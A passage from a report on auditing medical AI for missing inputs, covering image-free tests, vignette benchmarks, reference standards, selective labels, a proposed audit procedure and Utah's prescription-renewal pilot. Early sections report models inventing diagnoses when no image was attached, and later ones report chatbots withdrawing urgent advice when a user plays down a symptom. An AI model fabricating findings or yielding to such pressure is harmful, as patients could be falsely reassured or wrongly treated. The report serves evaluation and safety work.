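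Some of the invented findings would have been dangerous. Without an image, GPT-5 reported a normal chest X-ray, which could falsely reassure a patient whose X-ray had failed to upload. Gemini 3 Pro described a brain scan showing a stroke. When Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses while falsely stating that an image was attached, it named diseases far more often than it reported normal results. Heart attacks and melanoma, a skin cancer, were among the most common diagnoses.

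The rate depends heavily on how the researchers ask. *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026), a summary of later work at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a figure of only 18% for Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini. The paper behind it, *Hearsay* (2026), reports that Claude diagnosed melanoma 94% of the time when asked about an absent picture of a "skin mole", but always refused when the researchers changed the phrase to "skin lesion". An auditor therefore has to use the exact prompts of the planned deployment.

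*Hearsay* also describes answers in which the explanation states that there is no image but the diagnosis field is still filled in. In the condition where patients' demographic details affected the diagnoses most, 66% of Claude's invented diagnoses were of this kind. A person who read the explanation would catch the problem, but software that reads only the diagnosis field would act on the invented diagnosis. The test should therefore check whichever part of the output triggers the decision.

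Newer models still have this problem. In *Science Edge Evaluation*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed the images from 1,116 questions about laboratory results and tested 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Every model became less accurate, and average accuracy fell by 14.5 percentage points from about 35%, which suggests that the images mattered. Yet the models pointed out that the image was missing and withheld a conclusion in only 9.2% of their answers.

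That figure probably overstates the problem, because the prompt asked for an answer and some questions contained useful clues. Rates also varied widely between models, so the average doesn't show how the newest ones would perform. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) gives results for individual models on a related task, answering questions about 452 images from which an editor has removed an essential part of an object. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly reported in 47% of cases that the part wasn't visible, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 54% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 70%. Human annotators did so in 97.6%.

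### Catching a missing or wrong image

A model that doesn't detect a missing image can't be relied on to hand the case over, much like a driver-assistance system that gives no alert in glare. Its ability to recognise when to stop therefore can't justify letting it act alone, and something other than the model has to stop it.

One option is to add a separate detector that compares the image with the question and withholds the answer if the two don't seem related. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) found that 14 models answered without relevant visual evidence at rates of 57% to 75%, and that their detector of this kind reduced the rate to 7.5%. Such a detector might not catch an X-ray of the right body part from the wrong patient, because that image fits the question.

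Another option is to train the model to decline to answer. Ahmed and colleagues did this by pairing each training question with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four training runs. An AI judge scored the answers, and a check against human labels suggests that the judge overcounted unsupported ones.

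| Image and outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Blank image: answered anyway | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Unrelated image: answered anyway | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image of the same kind: answered anyway | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image: failed to answer | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The training almost eliminated the problem for blank images, but those are the easiest for ordinary software to detect. It helped much less with wrong images of the same kind, and it made the model fail to answer many more questions that it should have answered.

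Suppose a hospital sends 100,000 X-rays to this model, and 100 of them belong to the wrong patient. The training would prevent about 13 unsupported answers on those 100, but it would also make the model fail to answer roughly 12,000 more times when the X-ray was correct. Staff would have to handle all of those cases. Before letting the system act alone, the hospital would do better to have other software confirm that an X-ray has arrived and that its patient number matches the record, and block the decision if either check fails.

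## Tests that supply or omit information differently from real use

Even a system that uses all its inputs can get a misleading score if the test's inputs differ from those it will receive in deployment. Many tests of medical AI use vignettes, written case summaries for which someone has already selected the relevant facts. Suppose a vignette describes a patient with abdominal pain whose lower right abdomen is rigid and tender. A model that recommends surgery has reasoned well, but someone had to press on the abdomen to find this out. If the model will work by telephone, the test has supplied an examination result that the model couldn't get in deployment.

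The writer of a vignette also decides which symptoms to include. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) re-examined 60 vignettes from a widely reported test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot. The vignettes are written in the first person, as if by patients, but they give exact durations and numbers of inhaler doses, and half include data such as vital signs and laboratory values. Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that whoever wrote them had already done the mental work of triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care).

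Some tests reveal a case in stages, which is closer to practice. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models this way on 29 published cases in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, giving them symptoms first and examination findings and laboratory results later. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports in its summary *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* that every model reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the information. But at the start of a case, the models failed to produce an appropriate list of possible diagnoses more than 80% of the time.

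Missing information probably explains only part of that difference. A model got credit for a list only if the list included every correct option and no incorrect ones. If a model judges each of eight options correctly 80% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will fail 83% of such questions. The models also received the next findings even if their earlier answers were wrong. In a clinic, a doctor who doesn't think of a blood clot may never order the test that would have corrected the mistake.

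### Facts that a vignette leaves out

Vignettes can also withhold facts that the deployed system could easily get. The original test of ChatGPT Health reported that the system underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies. Half of the test's vignettes gave only symptoms, because the measurements had been deleted from a fuller version while the correct answer stayed the same. One describes a patient with type 1 diabetes who is developing ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, but omits the glucose reading that such a patient would normally have available. The prompt also required the model to choose an answer even if it would normally ask a question first.

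Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the four vignettes behind the headline figure to six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models underestimated the urgency in 17% of answers to the original prompts. When the researchers rewrote the same facts as a patient's message, the rate was 50% when the models could answer freely and 21% when they had to answer with a single letter. Every free answer scored as an error advised the patient to be seen the same day, one level below going to the emergency department immediately.

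Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free answers made the advice depend on something the model didn't know. A typical answer told the patient to check their glucose and go to the emergency department if it was high. The scoring treated this as a final decision, although in a real chat the patient could have replied with the reading. A test that ends after one message can't show what the system would do with that reply. The chance to reply doesn't make the advice safe, since it helps only patients who can take the measurement and will act on it.

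### The Oxford-led study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested what happens when ordinary people have to pass on the facts. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each. The researchers asked 1,298 UK adults to play the patient and randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no assigned model. People in this last group, the control, used whatever they normally would at home, mostly web searches.

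When the models received the full scenario, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and significantly worse at naming a relevant condition.

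It would be wrong to attribute the whole fall to missing information. The table shows how often a relevant condition appeared at each point.

| Model | Model given the full scenario | Somewhere in the conversation | In the participant's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points before the model named a relevant condition, and by at least 34 more afterwards. The later loss is a failure to convey or follow advice. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, so participants had to pick the right one without medical training. Giving the model more facts might have shortened the list, but it wouldn't have made people follow the advice.

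The earlier loss has several causes. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. In the other nine, the participant never did. The participants had all the facts in front of them, so a good question might have brought out the missing ones, but the published results don't show how often the models failed to ask and how often people failed to answer. The models also made some errors through lack of skill. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

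Bean and colleagues collected these data between August and October 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The participants also weren't ill. A doctor had written down the symptoms for them, so they didn't have to notice their own, but they had less reason than a real patient to describe the symptoms fully. The result about the test method is more durable. When GPT-4o played the patient instead, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but its scores on individual scenarios didn't predict which ones real people would find difficult.

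### Newer models that must gather the facts

*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 models on 333 cases written by clinicians. Each model had to question a simulated patient, order tests and record a diagnosis within 32 turns. GPT-4o diagnosed 66.4% of the cases correctly, compared with 87.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 90.7% for both Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The newest models are therefore much better at this task than the one in the Oxford-led study, at least with simulated patients.

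Fang and colleagues also gave some models a written intake summary, with the main complaint, medical history, medications and similar facts, instead of a conversation. DeepSeek V4 Pro diagnosed 63.9% of cases from the summary, and the published figures imply about 67% for GPT-5.4. When the models had to gather the information themselves, GPT-5.4 rose to 80.2% and DeepSeek V4 Pro fell to 29.4%. An auditor who saw only the summary scores would rate the two models almost equally. The models could also order tests during the conversation, which probably explains why GPT-5.4 did better there than with the summary.

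A model could reach the correct diagnosis without completing the assessment. Claude Opus 5 covered about 90% of the topics that clinicians had marked as essential, but completed all the required tests and other actions in only 44% of cases. It met every requirement, including the correct diagnosis, in 29.4% of cases, the best result of any model. The score treats trivial and dangerous omissions alike, so it doesn't measure how many assessments were safe. But a model that reaches the usual diagnosis without the test that would rule out a rarer one may do well on typical cases and badly on the exceptions.

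Some evidence also comes from real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE, a Google system, before an urgent appointment. AMIE couldn't examine them or read their records. For the 98 who then saw a clinician, its list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice matched it in 56%. Such a list is useful to a clinician who is about to examine the patient, but a system acting alone would often have to commit to one diagnosis. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, so the study can't show whether AMIE would have recognised one.

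### What asking can and can't supply

A capable system can ask for many of the facts it lacks, which is one objection to auditing for missing information. *SymptomAI* (2026) compared ways of running a conversation about symptoms and found that requiring follow-up questions gave more accurate results than letting the user lead. A standard list of medical-history questions did about as well as letting the model choose its own. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 802 US adults to an assistant with a structured interview or to a chatbot built on the same model with minimal instructions. The structured assistant's conversations matched the patient's health context more often. So a developer may be able to close this kind of gap without a better model.

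But the system can fill a gap by asking only if the patient knows the fact. Otherwise, the deployment has to let the system look it up or test for it. For example, a patient who owns a glucose meter can report a glucose level, but not a heart rhythm that nobody has recorded.

For some diagnoses, the decisive facts come almost entirely from tests. In *DynamicDx*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave five models videos of 71 neurological patients and let them ask questions and order tests. They then reran the final step, replacing some of the information each model had gathered with what it had gathered without the video. Accuracy fell by 12.1 percentage points when they replaced the test results, but by only 0.3 when they replaced the answers about the patient's history, partly because the patients' records answered few of the history questions. When they supplied the decisive results directly,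 accuracy rose by 39 to 59 points, to between 73% and 93%. A chatbot that can ask questions but can't order tests would probably lack the facts that matter most for such patients.

Patients' answers can also mislead. In *SIM-UT* (2026), triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma tended to withdraw urgent advice when a simulated user played down a symptom, even though the user had added no new medical facts. In the version for Kenya, the urgent advice initially held in only two of nine scenarios. After revisions, the ChatGPT and MedGemma versions kept it in all nine. A developer can fix this failure because the chatbots already had the important fact and stopped acting on it, but the problem is harder when a patient never mentions the symptom.

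### An answer key made from the same information

To score a system, someone has to decide what the right answers are. If the people who write this reference standard have only the system's inputs, they may make the same mistakes as the system, and those mistakes will be scored as correct.

Of the 1,000 callers in the palpation example, who all give the same answers by telephone, 50 need surgery. Suppose doctors write the answer key from the call transcripts. Because 95% of such callers don't need surgery, the doctors reasonably mark every case "stay at home". The table compares two services, using the costs from that example.

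| | System that reads the transcript | Clinician who palpates |
|---|---|---|
| Callers referred | 0 | 135 |
| Agreement with the doctors' key | 100% | 86.5% |
| Surgical cases missed | 50 | 10 |
| Loss per caller | 5 | 1.95 |

The system gets a perfect score while missing every surgical case. The clinician loses marks for all 135 referrals, including the 40 for patients who needed one. Adding more doctors to the panel wouldn't help if they all read the same transcripts, and their agreement would make the answer key look more reliable than it is.

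The answer key in the Oxford-led study also came from doctors who read the same scenarios as the models. That is reasonable for invented patients, since no facts about them exist outside the text. But it means the study could measure how well facts pass between a person and a model, and couldn't detect harm from not examining the patient.

A reference standard can share errors with the system in less obvious ways. In the AMIE study, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's output worked out each final diagnosis from eight weeks of medical records. However, the clinicians who wrote those records had been sent AMIE's transcript, including its list of diagnoses, before the appointment. For 52 of the 98 patients, no diagnostic test confirmed the diagnosis, so an error that the clinician picked up from AMIE could have become part of the reference diagnosis. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for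 these patients, as one would expect if some errors carried over. But the difference was not statistically significant, and illnesses that need no test may be easier to diagnose.

### Outcomes known for only some cases

Using real outcomes avoids the problem of a shared answer key, but past decisions often determine which outcomes anyone records. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising it for machine learning in 2017. The paper also relates it to verification bias, a much older concern in medicine, which arises when only some patients get the test that would show whether they have the disease.

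Suppose nurses used to take the 1,000 calls and could hear how distressed each caller sounded, whereas the new system receives only a transcript. The nurses sent 200 callers to hospital, and 40 of them needed surgery. Of the 800 they kept at home, 10 needed surgery, but the service never found out. Its records therefore contain outcomes for only 200 callers, 20% of whom needed surgery.

A system trained on those outcomes would estimate a 20% chance of needing surgery for every such caller, when the true figure is 5%. It would look perfectly calibrated if the service tested it on the same kind of records. At the costs used earlier, it would refer everyone, with a loss of 9.5 per caller, compared with 5 for keeping everyone at home and 2.6 for the nurses.

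The bias can also run in the opposite direction. In bail decisions, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, nobody can observe whether a detained defendant would have missed court or committed another crime. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records. A judge detains 300 of them because of something said in the hearing, and half of those would have missed court. Of the 700 the judge releases, 10% miss court. The risk estimated from the released defendants is therefore 10%, but if an algorithm released all 1,000, 22% would miss court.

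Both examples depend on the nurses and the judge using information that is missing from the records. If they had chosen at random among cases with identical records, the known outcomes would have been representative of the rest. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) makes the same point about judges who observe more than the algorithm receives. The records are therefore most misleading where the old decision-maker had useful information that the new system lacks, which is the situation an audit needs to detect.

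Experts can estimate the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such estimates for neurological patients whose treatment decisions prevented anyone from observing whether they would have recovered. It evaluates these patients separately from those whose outcomes are certain, so the estimates at least aren't mixed with facts. But if the experts see only the records available to the model, they can make the same errors as the model, a problem that testing against real outcomes was meant to avoid.

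Following up a random sample of the unobserved cases is better where possible. The telephone service could contact some of the callers it kept at home and find out what happened to them. It would need a large sample, because only 1.25% of these callers needed surgery. If it contacted 100, it would have more than a one-in-four chance of finding no missed cases. Releasing people on bail at random would be hard to justify, so the bail research described earlier relied on differences between judges.

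### Reproducing the real conditions

A useful test gives the system the same information, in the same form, that it will receive in deployment. A test for a telephone service should use callers' own words, including irrelevant details and omissions, and provide no examination findings. If the deployed system will have access to earlier records or conversations, the test should include them, because a reply that looks safe on its own can be dangerous for someone who mentioned a pregnancy last week. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which draws on 15,555 real health conversations, scores replies both in isolation and against what the user disclosed in earlier conversations.

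If the system will be able to ask questions in use, the test should also let it ask, and put it at a disadvantage if it doesn't. In *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a psychiatric test, a model that commits to a diagnosis receives no more information, while one that asks gets the next part of the case. This measures whether a model keeps gathering information, but not whether it asks for the right information. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend writing the patient's answers in advance, which would make it easier to check whether a model asks about a particular fact. Scripted answers can't show whether real people would supply that fact, so the test also needs real users, as Bean and colleagues recommend.

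A test must not give the system information it will lack in deployment, even through hints. This is difficult because clinicians order tests for diseases they suspect, so the presence of a result is itself a clue. To avoid this, Li and colleagues filled in expected results for tests that the original doctors hadn't run. But they derived those results from the confirmed diagnosis, so the results could also hint at it, and neutralising them reduced the benefit of video from 14.9 to 10.1 percentage points.

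The instructions can cause a similar problem. *MedAction* (2026) marks some tests as unavailable in its prompt and instructs the model to treat this as a reason to consider other diagnoses. That might work on cases where a test is missing because the original doctors saw no need for it. But in a rural clinic without a scanner, the lack of a scan is not evidence about whether the patient has a tumour. A model that learned to change its diagnosis because a test was unavailable would do harm there. It should instead send the patient somewhere with a scanner.

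The answers used to score a system should come from a source that the system doesn't have, for every case or for a random sample. The AMIE study came close, because patients chatted with the system and then saw a clinician, who could examine those who came in person. But the clinicians also had the chat transcript. If the clinic had withheld it for a random half of the patients, the diagnoses for that half would have been independent of AMIE's. Comparing the two halves would also have shown how much AMIE's suggestions influenced the diagnoses used to score it.

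## Carrying out an audit before granting decision authority

A test can expose a gap only if its designers thought of the missing fact, so an audit has to start by finding out which facts matter. No established standard sets out how to do this. The State of Utah, in a set of slides on AI in medicine, notes a wider lack of any standard for governing AI that works with limited physician supervision. The following steps are therefore a proposal:

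1. Define the decision, the available actions and the cost of each kind of error.
2. List every channel that competent people use when they make this decision on the spot.
3. Mark each channel as present, degraded, obtainable by asking, or absent.
4. Estimate how often the channel would change the decision, and how much loss that would save.
5. Test whether the system uses the channels it has and notices when one fails.
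6. Choose a remedy for each gap that matters, and set the level of authority.
7. Write down what will trigger a review.

### Defining the decision

The organisation has to specify which patients the system will deal with, what it can do for them, and what happens to them now. "Triage of abdominal pain" is too vague to audit. The organisation also has to decide how serious each kind of error is before anyone knows the results, because that determines which gaps matter. In the palpation example, the missing examination stopped mattering once a missed case was serious enough to justify referring everyone.

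The auditors should also check that the system is predicting the right thing. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes an algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted future costs instead of medical need, and hospitals had spent less on equally ill Black patients. A target closer to need would have raised the share of Black patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. An auditor who accepted the target and looked only for missing inputs might have found nothing wrong, since the algorithm had the inputs it needed to predict costs.

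### Listing the channels

By watching people work, auditors can find information that those people use without thinking, such as how a patient walks into the room. Interviews can bring out facts that come up too rarely to observe. Interviewers do better to ask about recent cases in which someone changed their mind, because people who are asked "what information do you use?" tend to give the official list. Incident files add facts that nobody obtained in time. The auditors should also talk to the people who deal with the consequences, such as surgeons who operate on patients who were first sent home.

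The list needs to cover what the system learns after a decision and how cases reach it, since one of the British patients died after her request failed to reach a doctor.

The auditors then mark each channel according to how the deployment actually runs. A link to medical records might appear in the design but return nothing for patients from another hospital. "Obtainable by asking" needs its own label because the system may not ask and the patient may not know.

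### Estimating, testing and choosing a remedy

Most missing channels don't matter, and a rough calculation can remove many of them from the list. Suppose an earlier operation or scan would change the advice for 2% of callers, half of those callers wouldn't mention it when asked, and each wrong decision causes an average loss of 20. A link to medical records would reduce the expected loss by 0.02 × 0.5 × 20, or 0.2 per caller, compared with 3.05 for palpation in the earlier example. Where clinicians disagree about the numbers, the auditors can use the highest plausible figures and drop the channel if the resulting reduction is still negligible. They should check combinations of facts before dropping anything.

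The auditors need data for the remaining channels. They can run ExpertTest on old decision records, or take a random sample of new cases, let the system commit to a decision, and then have someone obtain the missing fact and decide again. Sampling is slower, but it measures the effect of a particular fact.

Input-removal tests then show whether the system uses what it receives. In a chat, the auditors could change the patient's answer about medicines and check that the advice changes when it should. They could also leave the answer blank and check that the system asks again instead of assuming the patient takes nothing. A channel the system ignores counts as absent until a later version passes the test.

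Adding the missing channel is often the best remedy, but a new channel can bring new errors. Gamus, Chodick and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk Management Framework for Triadic Telemedicine (RMFTT)*, studied arrangements in which a nurse examines the patient in person for a remote physician. The nurse takes measurements, operates the instruments, handles the data and passes messages, so one person's mistake can affect everything the physician receives. Their review found no primary studies of diagnostic accuracy with such a nurse, although the Catalan study of children described earlier is one. The framework's severity ratings are the researchers' own judgements, so the framework is more useful as a checklist than as evidence of how often things go wrong.

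If the organisation can't add the channel, it can lower the system's authority, exclude some cases from the start, hand some cases to a person or require the system to ask a question. A handover helps only if the person who takes over can obtain the missing fact. It also needs a rule that selects cases using information the system does receive, such as the patient's age or the type of complaint.

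Finally, the organisation decides in advance what would make it reconsider the system's authority. Konrad and colleagues recommend documented thresholds, a named person with the power to restrict the system, and measuring the time between a breach and the response. Organisations seldom plan even the monitoring. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 9.0% of documents for AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration included a prospective study of the device after release. For missing channels, the triggers should include changes outside the software, such as a clinic that stops offering same-day appointments.

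### An audit of a chat service for abdominal pain

In this example, adults with abdominal pain describe their symptoms to an AI system in a text chat. The system can ask questions but has no access to medical records. It can send the patient to hospital, book a same-day clinic examination, or advise staying at home. The serious error is advising someone who needs urgent treatment to stay at home. The entries in the table are illustrative, and a real service would need its own clinicians to make these judgements.

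| Channel | What it might reveal | Status | Could it change the decision? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's description of the pain | Sudden onset, or pain that worsens with movement | Present | Yes | Test with real patients' own words |
| Possible pregnancy | A pregnancy outside the womb | Obtainable by asking, though the patient may not know | Yes | Fixed question, and a same-day test if pregnancy is possible |
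| Current medicines | Blood thinners, or steroids that can mask symptoms | Obtainable by asking | Yes | Fixed question |
| Temperature and pulse | Infection or blood loss | Degraded: home readings only | Sometimes | Ask, and never treat a missing reading as normal |
| Past operations and scans | Scar tissue that can block the bowel | Partly obtainable by asking; records absent | Sometimes | Ask now, and link records if a trial shows a benefit |
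| Appearance and movement | Pallor, or a patient who lies very still | Absent | Sometimes | Video call with a nurse in doubtful cases |
| Relative's account | Confusion, or symptoms the patient plays down | Absent unless a relative joins | Yes, for some older patients | Hand over if the patient can't give a clear history |
| Palpation | A rigid abdomen or a trapped hernia | Absent | Yes, at medium risk | Same-day examination |
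| Blood tests and scans | Infection or a blocked bowel | Absent | Yes | Clinic or hospital |

Asking questions can close or narrow several of these gaps, but it can't replace touching the patient, so part of the audit is working out which patients need an examination. With the costs and accuracy used in the palpation example, the result can change the decision only if the patient's chance of needing surgery is between about 1.2% and 31%. Referral becomes worthwhile when that chance reaches 9.1%. Below 1.2%, even a positive result leaves the chance under this threshold, and above 31%, even a negative result leaves it over. If each examination also has a burden of 1, in the same units as the costs, the range shrinks to between 2.5% and 28%.

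Ignoring that burden, the audit might lead to this decision:

| Chance of needing surgery | Authority |
|---|---|
| Above 31%, or any sign on a fixed list of warnings | The system sends the patient to hospital, acting alone |
| 1.2% to 31% | The system books a same-day examination, acting alone, but may not close the case |
| Below 1.2% | The system drafts advice to stay at home, and a nurse speaks to the patient before it becomes final |

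The system gets more freedom to send people to hospital than to keep them at home, because the missing examination would not have changed the decision to send a high-risk patient to hospital. Keeping someone at home is right only if the system has put the patient in the correct group, so in those cases the nurse has to speak to the patient instead of only reading the chat.

The service could let the system give home advice on its own once it has followed up enough of those patients. If it traces 240 people chosen at random from the lowest group and none needed surgery, that is just enough to show with 95% confidence that the true share needing surgery is low enough. But a good system would usually fail this test. If the true share is 0.5%, a sample of 240 has only a 30% chance of containing no surgical cases. With a sample of 1,000, the service could accept up to six cases, and the same system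 would pass about three times in four.

At night, when no clinic is open, patients in the middle group can only go to hospital or wait at home until morning. A nurse on the telephone can't palpate either, so transferring these patients to one would not supply the missing examination. At these costs, the service should send patients whose risk is above 9.1% to hospital and give the others the first appointment of the day, with instructions about what to do if the pain gets worse. Some patients would be harmed while waiting. The service might reasonably accept this if nobody else would have answered them, but it should record this choice.

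The bands depend on the accuracy of the system's risk estimates. If the developer based these only on patients who went to hospital, they could be badly wrong for everyone else. The bands also treat "needs surgery" as one condition, whereas a real service would need separate limits for problems such as a pregnancy outside the womb. The service's review triggers could include a new model version, a day with no clinic appointments left, a jump in unanswered questions about medicines, or any death within a week of home advice.

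### Existing practices that do part of the work

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method developed by Nancy Leveson at MIT, includes a systematic search for missing channels. Analysts draw the system as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. They ask when giving or withholding each command would be dangerous, then look for reasons the controller might make that mistake. One possible reason is that the design lacks the necessary feedback, which is a structural gap.

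For the chat service, the analysts would start with the command "stay at home" and a patient whose bowel is blocked. They would find that the service gets no feedback from the patient's abdomen, and none of any kind after the chat ends, so it couldn't detect that its advice had been wrong. STPA is useful before launch because it needs no past data. But it is deliberately qualitative and doesn't estimate how often a gap matters, so a thorough analysis of a medical service could produce a very long, unranked list of gaps.

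ISO 21448, a car industry standard published in 2022, covers systems that are dangerous even though nothing has broken. It calls their flaws "functional insufficiencies", which include sensors that can't cope with certain conditions and designs that fail to allow for a situation. Examples are a camera blinded by low sun and the Cruise taxi. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them, and requires the developer to reduce the known hazardous ones and look for unknown ones. The remedies resemble those of the audit and include improving the system, restricting where it operates and handing control to the driver. But the standard was written for road vehicles, which engineers can test by driving routes and recording what happens, and a hospital has no equivalent way to search for the patients its AI system would misjudge.

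The EU's AI Act requires checks on a system's data, but these don't clearly cover a fact that no dataset ever contained. Developers of high-risk systems must identify gaps in their training, validation and test data that would prevent compliance with the Act. Organisations that use the systems must ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as they control those data. The Act also requires human oversight by people who understand the system's limitations and can override it. It doesn't require them to have any information that the system lacks, so a nurse who reads only the chat could probably meet this requirement.

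Organisations also have more time before these duties apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices. Ragnedda and Ruiu suggest using the delay to improve the assessments, and a list of missing channels would be a modest addition.

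The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations document a system's knowledge limits and how people will oversee its output, and decide whether to go ahead with deployment. These are the first and last steps of an audit, but the framework is voluntary and does not specify the steps between them. A company could follow it by noting that a chatbot "cannot perform physical examinations" and then deploying it without working out which patients need an examination.

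### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's pilot with Doctronic is a real, documented grant of authority, so it can be compared with these steps. The state's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) runs for 12 months and sets out what the system receives. Patients prove their identity and photograph their prescription label. The system checks Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed medicines, and asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and whether the patient has had any necessary blood tests. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but can't start a new drug or change a dose.

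The agreement increases the system's authority in phases. Physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before they reach the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after it is made. In the third phase, clinicians would check only a random sample, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). The state has apparently made the first phase stricter than the agreement's text. Deseret News (2026) reported that the system had to complete at least 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes before moving on, or at least 2,250 in total.

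*Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) reports, from company data that journalists obtained, that patients made 2,317 requests between January and September and the system completed fewer than 600. At that pace, the first phase would take almost three years. However, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

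The state did examine one missing channel, the patient's health record, in detail. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy listed what the record might contain that Surescripts doesn't, such as kidney function, blood pressure trends, a recent pregnancy or a hospital note that stopped the drug. It considered requiring access to the record or a free telehealth appointment, recommending them and noting why patients decline, or changing nothing. It chose to recommend them, partly because 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and a requirement could shut many of them out.

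The Office also argued that the record would add little, because the list of eligible drugs already excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring. But its own memo calls for current laboratory values on file before release, along with regular physician visits, for the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel. For the diuretic chlorthalidone, it calls for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. Nonalgorithmic adds that levothyroxine and sacubitril-valsartan, which are also on the list, need blood tests to be used safely.

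These drug-by-drug conditions are better than the general recommendation because they limit the system's authority where a particular fact is missing and leave other renewals alone. They also show the value of asking practitioners, since the Office wrote them after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards publicly raised concerns. The Office had consulted several clinicians before launch and removed some drugs on their advice, but the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it learned of the agreement only afterwards.

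The automatic handovers are a weaker safeguard. The system must pass a case to a physician if it detects complexity, conflicting information or signs of a complication. But "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see", as researchers wrote in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, in a passage that Nonalgorithmic quotes. For example, a patient whose kidneys are slowly failing may feel well, answer every question normally and trigger no handover.

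The measures used to judge the first phase don't address this problem either. They are the share of requests approved, agreement between physicians and the system, and whether the process works technically. In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the system on safety grounds, so the reviews do catch some errors. Physicians also thought 31% of the system's refusals were too cautious, and Fierce Healthcare reports that the company can adjust the system to approve more. If those physicians had only the information the system had collected, this adjustment could increase approvals without giving the system any of the information it lacked.

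A more useful test would draw on patients who agree to share their records. One physician could judge each renewal from the system's information alone, and another could judge it with the full record. The rate at which they disagree, minus the rate at which two physicians disagree when both have the full record, would estimate how often the missing record changes the decision. The result would not cover everyone, because patients who agree may differ from those who decline, and patients without a regular doctor have no record to share.

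Renewing a prescription without an appointment can also remove a source of information for other decisions. The chair of the licensing board told the Associated Press that patients' circumstances have often changed when he sees them after six months. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports Stanford professor Michelle Mello's related concern that fewer visits mean fewer chances for preventive care. An audit limited to the renewal decision would miss this loss. The pilot reduces it by requiring a clinician visit after a limited number of renewals.

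Mello also objected that the state had no plans for an independent evaluation. That has since partly changed. Ten volunteer clinicians are reviewing the company's figures, and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state has added outside evaluators, along with pilots in acne care and postpartum physical therapy. Both kinds of care normally involve looking at or touching the patient, so the evaluators will need to check for missing channels there too.

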